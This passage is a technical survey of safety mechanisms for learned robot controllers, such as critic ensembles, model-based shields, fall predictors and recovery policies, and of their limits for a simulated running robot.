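Training ten actors does not ensure that at least one of them will propose a safe action. Tests can estimate how often all ten fail together, but they cannot show that this never happens. Drawing more candidates at random makes a miss less likely but does not rule it out. In Stolz and colleagues' tests with a drone that moves in three dimensions, the safe set took up 25% of the possible commands on average. If the safe set were always that size, ten commands drawn uniformly at random would all miss it 5.6% of the time, and 32 would all miss it about 0.01% of the time. A miss is more likely in states where the safe set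 is smaller.

A verified fallback can close this gap. Krasowski and colleagues describe one such method, which Shao and others published in 2021. When a proposed action is unsafe, the method samples several nearby actions and executes the closest one that passes the safety check. If none passes, it executes a failsafe action.

A shield can plan ahead so that a fallback is always available. Before executing an action, it searches for a sequence of later commands that leads to a state where a known controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. At the next step it searches for a new sequence, and if it finds none, it continues with the old one. If an ensemble of actors used this kind of shield, safety would depend entirely on the check and the stored plan, and the actors would affect only how well the system performs.

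### Shields with a learned model

When nobody can write down a reliable model, a controller can learn one from experience. *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2024) uses a world model, a network that learns to predict how a situation will develop. At every step, the shield simulates many possible futures under the ordinary controller and counts how many stay safe for the next n steps. If the share is high enough, the controller's action goes ahead; otherwise, a backup policy trained to minimise violations takes over.

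Their guarantee is that the estimated probability of staying safe is within ε of the true one, with a confidence of at least 1 − δ. It requires

m ≥ (2/ε²) ln(2/δ)

simulated futures. An error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence takes 738. If each covers 25 decisions, or one second for Huang and colleagues' runner, the shield must simulate 18,450 steps before every decision. It also allows for the possible error by demanding a correspondingly higher share of safe futures, so with an error of 0.1 it could never certify a risk below 10%. Reducing the error to 0.01 would take almost 74,000 futures.

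The theorem also assumes that the learned model's divergence from the real system is at most ε²/(2n²) in every state. Divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. For an error ε of 0.1 and n = 25 decisions, the limit is 0.000008. Goodall and Belardinelli call this assumption quite strong and note that it may hold only after the agent has explored the whole state space sufficiently. They suggest that accuracy in the states that matter for safety may be enough. The guarantee covers only the decision to let the ordinary controller continue. After a rejection, safety depends on how well the backup policy has learned its task.

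They tested the method in Safety Gym, a set of tasks in which a simulated vehicle must reach goals while avoiding hazards. The comparison method used the same kind of world model but with an adjustable penalty instead of a shield. On the simplest task, violations during training fell from about 25,000 with the penalty to 9,400 with the shield, while the final return fell from 19.2 to 17.3. On a harder task, violations fell from about 52,000 to 30,000, but the return fell from 15.8 to 10.6. Thousands of violations still occurred with the shield on both tasks, whereas an exact shield can prevent them all.

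Without further changes, the two policies could also work against each other. The ordinary policy drove towards a hazard on the shortest route to the goal, the backup policy braked, and the ordinary policy then drove forward again. Goodall and Belardinelli reduced the problem by penalising the ordinary policy for violations during training, but this is not possible for actors that must stay unchanged.

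Running a safety critic trained on recorded failures, like the one in *Recovery RL*, takes far less computation per decision than simulating hundreds of futures, but the critic can only estimate an action's risk from its resemblance to past cases.

### Why a runner is hard to shield

Exact methods quickly become impractical as the number of state dimensions grows. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis, an established technique, computes the states from which a system can stay safe despite disturbances. According to Krasowski and colleagues, it is infeasible for systems with more than four state dimensions. The 2017 runner's state had 41 numbers, and a grid that divided each into only two ranges would have about 2.2 trillion cells. Methods that follow whole sets of states forward in time scale better, but Krasowski and colleagues found that one step of their own calculation required too much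 computation for systems larger than their drone.

Contacts make prediction harder still, because the forces on a foot depend on whether it is in the air, on the ground or against a ball. If the predicted range of toe heights includes the top of the ball, some predicted futures contain a clean step and others a trip. A shield that must allow for the worst case has to reject the step, even if a trip is very unlikely. A designer can use a simpler model of the body and treat everything it leaves out as a disturbance. But the larger the disturbance, the fewer actions the shield can verify as safe, and fast strides close to an obstacle would probably be among the first it could no longer verify.

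A wheeled robot can often stop and a drone can hover, but a legged runner has no such simple fallback. It would need a controller proven to bring it to a stand from any stride the shield permits.

Stolz and colleagues applied continuous masking to Walker2D, a simulated two-legged walker. Their mask limited the combined strength of the six joint commands, as if the walker ran on a battery with a maximum power output. It was not meant to prevent falls. They chose this rule partly because computing safe sets takes considerable expertise. About 92% of the possible commands broke the limit, and any such command ended the episode.

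Ordinary PPO learned nothing useful under this rule and earned an average return of 1.2. Replacing forbidden commands at random raised the return to 235, and the ray mask raised it to 1,942, with large differences between runs. The distributional mask was about 170 times slower than ordinary training, so Stolz and colleagues left it out. PPO trained without the power limit did slightly better than the ray mask, but almost all its commands would have broken the limit.

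The masks guaranteed that every executed command respected the power limit, but not that the walker would keep its balance, because the limit was the same in every state, even when the walker was already toppling. The higher returns show that a mask can make learning much easier, but they are not evidence that it can detect or block an action that makes failure unavoidable.

The table compares what the three approaches would need and offer if a designer added them to a set of trained actors.

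| | Critic ensemble | Safety critic | Model-based shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required knowledge | A reward and stored experience | Stored experience that includes labelled failures | A safety rule and a model that covers every possible outcome |
| Guarantee | None with learned critics | Bounds on failure that rest on unrealistic assumptions or are too loose to use | No violations if the model is right and the start is safe; only a probability if the model is learned |
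| Fallback | None; the best-scored candidate runs | The least risky candidate or a recovery policy | A verified safe action; a learned backup policy if the model is learned |
| Cost per step | 110 network evaluations for ten actors and ten critics | At least one extra evaluation per candidate | From looking up a stored answer to simulating hundreds of futures |
| Typical failure | The critics overrate the same dooming action, or no candidate is safe | It underestimates an unfamiliar risk or rejects too much | The model omits something that happens, or the shield rejects useful actions |

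## Unfamiliar conditions and disasters that arrive late

Huang and colleagues tested their controllers in the simulator they had trained in, so the ground and the mechanics of the body were familiar. A real robot would eventually meet conditions missing from its critics' training data. Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) provide the clearest test of whether an ensemble still helps in such conditions. In *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, they used two simple games to study whether an agent can avoid a familiar danger in an unfamiliar layout. The actions are discrete, unlike a runner's muscle signals. In the first game, each network scores every possible move, so any safe move is among the candidates and only the scoring can fail.

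### Two games with lava

The first game is a five-by-five grid with one goal and one cell of lava. Kenton and colleagues trained deep Q-networks (DQNs), which are critics for discrete actions, and treated a step into the lava as a catastrophe. Even after training on 1000 layouts, an agent controlled by a single network still walked into the lava in some new ones.

Two changes made this significantly less common, even with few training layouts. One was to average the scores of nine separately trained networks. In one of the paper's examples, a single network scores the move into the lava highest, but the average of all nine does not. The other was a blocker, a classifier trained on recorded moves labelled by whether they had led straight into lava. If it rates the best-scored move as too dangerous, the agent tries the next best, and if it rejects every move, the episode ends. This is a true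 veto, and its fallback always works because Kenton and colleagues count an unfinished episode as an acceptable failure, but a runner in mid-stride can't safely stop this way. With more than 100 training layouts, the agent using the blocker reached the goal less often than the plain network, possibly because of too many false alarms.

In the second game, CoinRun, the agent runs and jumps towards a coin across platforms. Kenton and colleagues trained five agents with PPO on 10 to 200 levels, then combined them by majority vote or by averaging their preferences among moves. Neither method significantly reduced falls into lava on new levels, though there was a slight improvement with 10 training levels.

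Kenton and colleagues suspect the difference lies in when the harm occurs. In the grid, the lava is one step away from the bad move. In CoinRun, the agent jumps and lands in the lava a few steps later. The jump is the dooming action, because nothing the agent does in mid-air can prevent the landing. A blocker trained on immediate harm would allow the jump and reject the moves just before the lava, when it is too late to help. A critic trained with the Bellman equation can in principle carry the low value of the landing back to the jump, although discounting weakens the warning as the delay grows.

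The two experiments differ in other ways, so they don't isolate the effect of delay. The CoinRun experiment used a different learning algorithm, five agents instead of nine, and no blocker. More importantly, it had no critic to rank the moves. The result suggests that combining agents' preferences may not help in new levels, but it doesn't directly test Huang and colleagues' method.

### Asking for help

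Kenton and colleagues then tried using the five CoinRun agents' value functions to raise an alarm instead of choosing a move. The alarm combined the mean and the spread of the five values:

U = α × mean + β × spread

The test used 1000 unseen levels. For agents trained on 10 levels, the ensemble's mean and spread together predicted a catastrophe one step ahead better than the mean alone. Adding the spread helped less for predictions ten steps ahead or when the agents had trained on more levels. Ten-step predictions were also much less accurate overall.

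This suggests that the alarm works best when it is least useful, because one step before the lava the agent is already in the air and a person who took over could not save it. For Huang and colleagues' runner, ten decisions last 0.4 seconds, so even a reliable ten-step warning would leave a person little time to act. Another controller would probably have to take over instead, and it would have to be called before the fall becomes unavoidable.

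An automatic system can intervene in time when a robot loses its balance more slowly. In *Standing Tall*, Prabhakaran, Grizzle and Mungai (2025) tested a fall predictor on Digit, a two-legged robot 1.6 metres tall, as it was pushed while standing. In simulation, the predictor gave an average of 1.17 seconds' warning, and switching to a recovery controller prevented 97% of the falls.

But the predictor had learned only from pushes to the middle of the back. When pushes came from other directions, its false-positive rate rose from zero to 8%, and to 13% for pushes from the side. In the last second before a fall, its average error in estimating the remaining time rose from 0.01 to about 0.25 seconds. Further training on a few hundred side pushes brought false positives back to almost zero but delayed the warnings by about 0.17 seconds. An alarm meant for unfamiliar conditions can therefore become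 less reliable in those conditions. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) treats detecting an unreliable safety filter as a separate task, because the robot may otherwise keep operating after the filter has failed.

### A safety policy that takes over too late

Unfamiliar states can also appear when the environment has not changed. In *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025) first trained a safety policy to bring a system back to a calm state from almost anywhere. They then froze it and trained a goal policy to reach chosen positions, with the safety policy available as a backup. They tested this on CartPole, in which a cart must balance a pole while moving along a track, and on a simulated drone. Both systems have states from which failure is unavoidable, and both fail if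 the controller does nothing.

An ensemble of five critics decides which policy acts. Each predicts a range of outcomes, from which the method estimates how many steps the safety policy would need to reach a calm state. To be cautious, it averages only the worst 10% of the predictions. The main CartPole version used two thresholds:

- The safety policy takes over when the estimate for its own proposed action exceeds 70 steps.
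- The goal policy gets control back when the estimate for the goal policy's proposed action drops below 30 steps.

The gap between the thresholds prevents rapid switching. Five more critics estimate how close the system will come to failure. If the margin is too small, the method treats the estimate as the longest possible time.

In the worst of 12 CartPole runs, the agent made 27 mistakes in 500,000 steps. An episode lasts at most 500 steps, so at most 2.7% of episodes ended in a mistake. The worst of nine drone runs had 7 mistakes in a million steps, or at most 0.35% of episodes. Some runs on each system had none. An ordinary goal-learning agent made far more mistakes, but it reached about 98% of its goals on CartPole, while the protected agent reached about 70%. Setting both thresholds to 30 steps eliminated the mistakes in every CartPole run, but the cart reached very few goals.

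Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues examined the remaining CartPole failures and found that the safety policy was in control every time. The critics had detected the danger, but the switch came too late. In the failure they describe in detail, the critics disagreed strongly before the mistake, and their disagreement rose and fell as control passed between the policies. The goal policy had a different aim, so it drove the cart into states that the safety policy had rarely visited in training, even though that training could start from any state. In those states, the safety policy was less skilled and its critics were less reliable.

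The cart, the track and the physics stayed the same, so the unfamiliar states came from the new goal policy. This can happen whenever a controller chooses actions in a new way, because its actions determine which states come next. A critic that was accurate on old runs may therefore not be accurate in the controller that uses it. The same problem applies to Huang and colleagues' separately trained critics.

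Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues suggest switching earlier when the critics disagree, or training the safety policy further while the goal policy explores, but they tested neither. In their example, the critics disagreed after each change of policy, so a simple alarm based on disagreement might also interrupt many harmless excursions.

Training a recovery policy on the kinds of states in which it will take over seems to help. For their four-legged robot, Zhang and colleagues started part of the recovery policy's training from states saved shortly before the walking policy fell. Under simulated forces of 300 to 600 newtons, the robot stayed up in 90.8% of disturbances, compared with 85.2% when the training left out the saved states. Replacing the learned safety critic with a fixed limit on how fast the body could tip lowered the figure to 68.4%. The test shows better handovers, but all the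 forces were within the range used in training, so it doesn't show protection against unfamiliar ones.

Another approach is to keep the system out of unfamiliar states. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) trains a safety filter to avoid both failures and states where a learned dynamics model is uncertain. As the agent collects data with the filter on, the model improves and the filter gradually becomes less restrictive. On a version of CartPole and a simulated two-legged walker, this reduced failures by two orders of magnitude compared with established safe-learning methods. However, the method depends on continued learning, and Huang and colleagues' networks are frozen.

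### A slippery track

Several tests from 2025 and 2026 show how legged robots cope with new surfaces, obstacles and sensor faults. None of them used a critic ensemble to choose among several actors, so the claims below about which part of Huang and colleagues' controller would fail first are inferences.

On a slippery track, the critics would probably fail first. The runner's state contains no measure of grip, so until a foot slides, the actors propose the same actions as on dry ground and the critics give them the same scores. One of the ten actors might happen to propose a shorter step that would hold, but nothing in the state would lead the critics to score it higher. The critics would also agree with each other about as much as usual, because the state would look familiar. On a surface as slippery as ice, perhaps none of the ten proposed actions would work.

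*RAIWAY* (2026) describes a real two-legged robot with large wheels that climbed a 16-centimetre wooden step in all 20 trials. On a granite staircase of ten slightly lower steps, it succeeded on about 85% of individual steps and reached the top in only 3 of 10 trials. The tyres could not catch on the rounded granite edges, so the wheels slipped and the robot toppled forwards. The training simulator did not model this kind of contact.

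A learned safety filter can have the same weakness. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025), a filter for a robot arm was trained to keep sweets from spilling out of a red Skittles bag. It still worked with bags of other colours. With a bag of M&Ms, which behaved differently when moved, it started to intervene before the spill but could not prevent it. A change in physics may be more dangerous than a change in appearance, because the filter can recognise the scene and still wrongly estimate how much time is left to prevent a failure.

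A controller could revise its safety estimates during use. In *Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly*, Tonkens, Kojima and colleagues (2026) did this with ground vehicles and quadcopters, which adapted to new obstacles and wind. But their method builds on reachability calculations, which scale too poorly for a runner.

### A second ball behind the first

If the state describes only the next ball and a second follows close behind, the critics would also be the first part to fail. Even an exact critic would give a step the same score wherever the hidden ball was, because the score averages over the ball's possible positions. The candidate set might contain a step that clears both balls, but the critics could not identify it.

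Once the runner has passed the first ball, the second appears in the state, and the runner has limited time to react. At four metres a second, a gap of two metres leaves half a second, or about 12 decisions, which may be enough to adjust a stride. A gap of half a metre would leave about three decisions.

If a visible ball were taller than any in training, the candidate actions would probably fail first, because no actor would have practised lifting its foot that high. The humanoid in *Robust Humanoid Walking on Compliant and Uneven Terrain with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) struggled with obstacles above 4 centimetres, the greatest unevenness it had met in training. One of the 2017 teams in the collection by Kidziński and colleagues added a margin by making each ball appear slightly larger to the runner than it was. The team reports that this made crossings more stable, but such a margin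 cannot help when a ball is missing from the state.

*Shield-Loco* (Shirwatkar, Sanokowski and colleagues, 2026) generates new candidates when the planned ones look unsafe. Its filter simulates the next five footsteps of a four-legged robot and, if it predicts a collision, searches for other places to put the feet, without changing the trained walking policy. This substantially reduced contact with obstacles in cluttered simulated scenes, but the filter requires the position and shape of every obstacle. It also replans only three times a second, so it could take about a third of a second to respond to an obstacle that suddenly appears.

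A robot that sees further ahead can be cautious before it commits to a movement. The Unitree G1 humanoid in *Watch Your Step* (2026) crossed a gap and a drop outside its training range. It slowed down before the gap, which the paper tentatively attributes to uncertainty in the robot's terrain map.

Uncertainty does not always rise so early. In *PROOF*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a four-legged robot with a depth camera to estimate its uncertainty about the terrain. When the robot jumped a gap, the uncertainty stayed low before take-off and rose sharply in the air, as the edge left the camera's view. An alarm based on this uncertainty would have come too late to stop a bad jump and would have been a false alarm during a good one.

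PROOF uses a separate learned gate, with this uncertainty as one of its inputs, to ignore the camera when the image is unreliable, and the robot then walks by feel. In simulation with badly corrupted images, it crossed slopes, stairs and rough ground in 95 to 100% of trials. A version that had not been trained to walk without vision failed every time. The fallback therefore has to be trained in advance, and it works only where the robot doesn't need to see. Wang and colleagues left gaps out of this test because a robot can't prepare for a gap it can't see, and a runner that ignored the balls would have the same problem.

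### Readings that arrive late

If sensing were delayed, the first problem would be timing. The actors might propose good actions and the critics might rank them correctly, but both would be responding to a state the runner had already left.

How much a delay harms a robot arm's performance depends on whether the arm keeps moving during it. In *Homeward* (2026), success rates for simulated arms running ordinary policies fell by 15 to 48 percentage points when the arms acted on observations a quarter of a second old, and rates for arms using the paper's method fell by 38 to 70. When the arm paused for the same time and then acted on a current observation, the paper's method lost at most 3.7 points. *Stop to Decide* (2026) applies the same idea to a four-legged robot that must notice when it has reached the top of a staircase. A robot that keeps climbing moves a little further during every delayed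 control step and may overshoot the platform. When the robot stood still to decide, the speed of the control loop made little difference.

*Reinforcement Learning on Cost-Constrained Quadrupedal Hardware* (Weddington, Ölveczky and Baccus, 2026) reports a measured delay of 76 milliseconds between command and movement on a $300 four-legged robot. A runner cannot pause, and at four metres a second it covers about 30 centimetres in that time, far more than the few centimetres that can separate a clean step from a trip.

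Weddington and colleagues also fed two trained networks joint readings with an extra delay of up to 320 milliseconds. The network without memory produced commands that shrank to a fraction of their normal size, while the recurrent network kept producing a steady walking rhythm. The test examined only the commands, so it does not show whether a robot would stay upright. A rhythm that continues without fresh readings may also be of little use to a runner who has to change stride for a ball.

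If the delay is known and constant, the networks can take it into account. They need the latest state together with the commands that have been sent but have not yet taken effect:

(s_t, a_{t−1}, a_{t−2}, …, a_{t−k})

Here k is the delay measured in decisions, about two for a 76-millisecond delay and Huang and colleagues' 40-millisecond decisions. Their networks received three consecutive frames of observations, which show how the body is moving but not which commands have yet to take effect. Adding those commands to the input would mean retraining both actors and critics. If the runner has to correct a stumble within a fifth of a second, it has five decisions, and the delay would still use up about two of them after that retraining.
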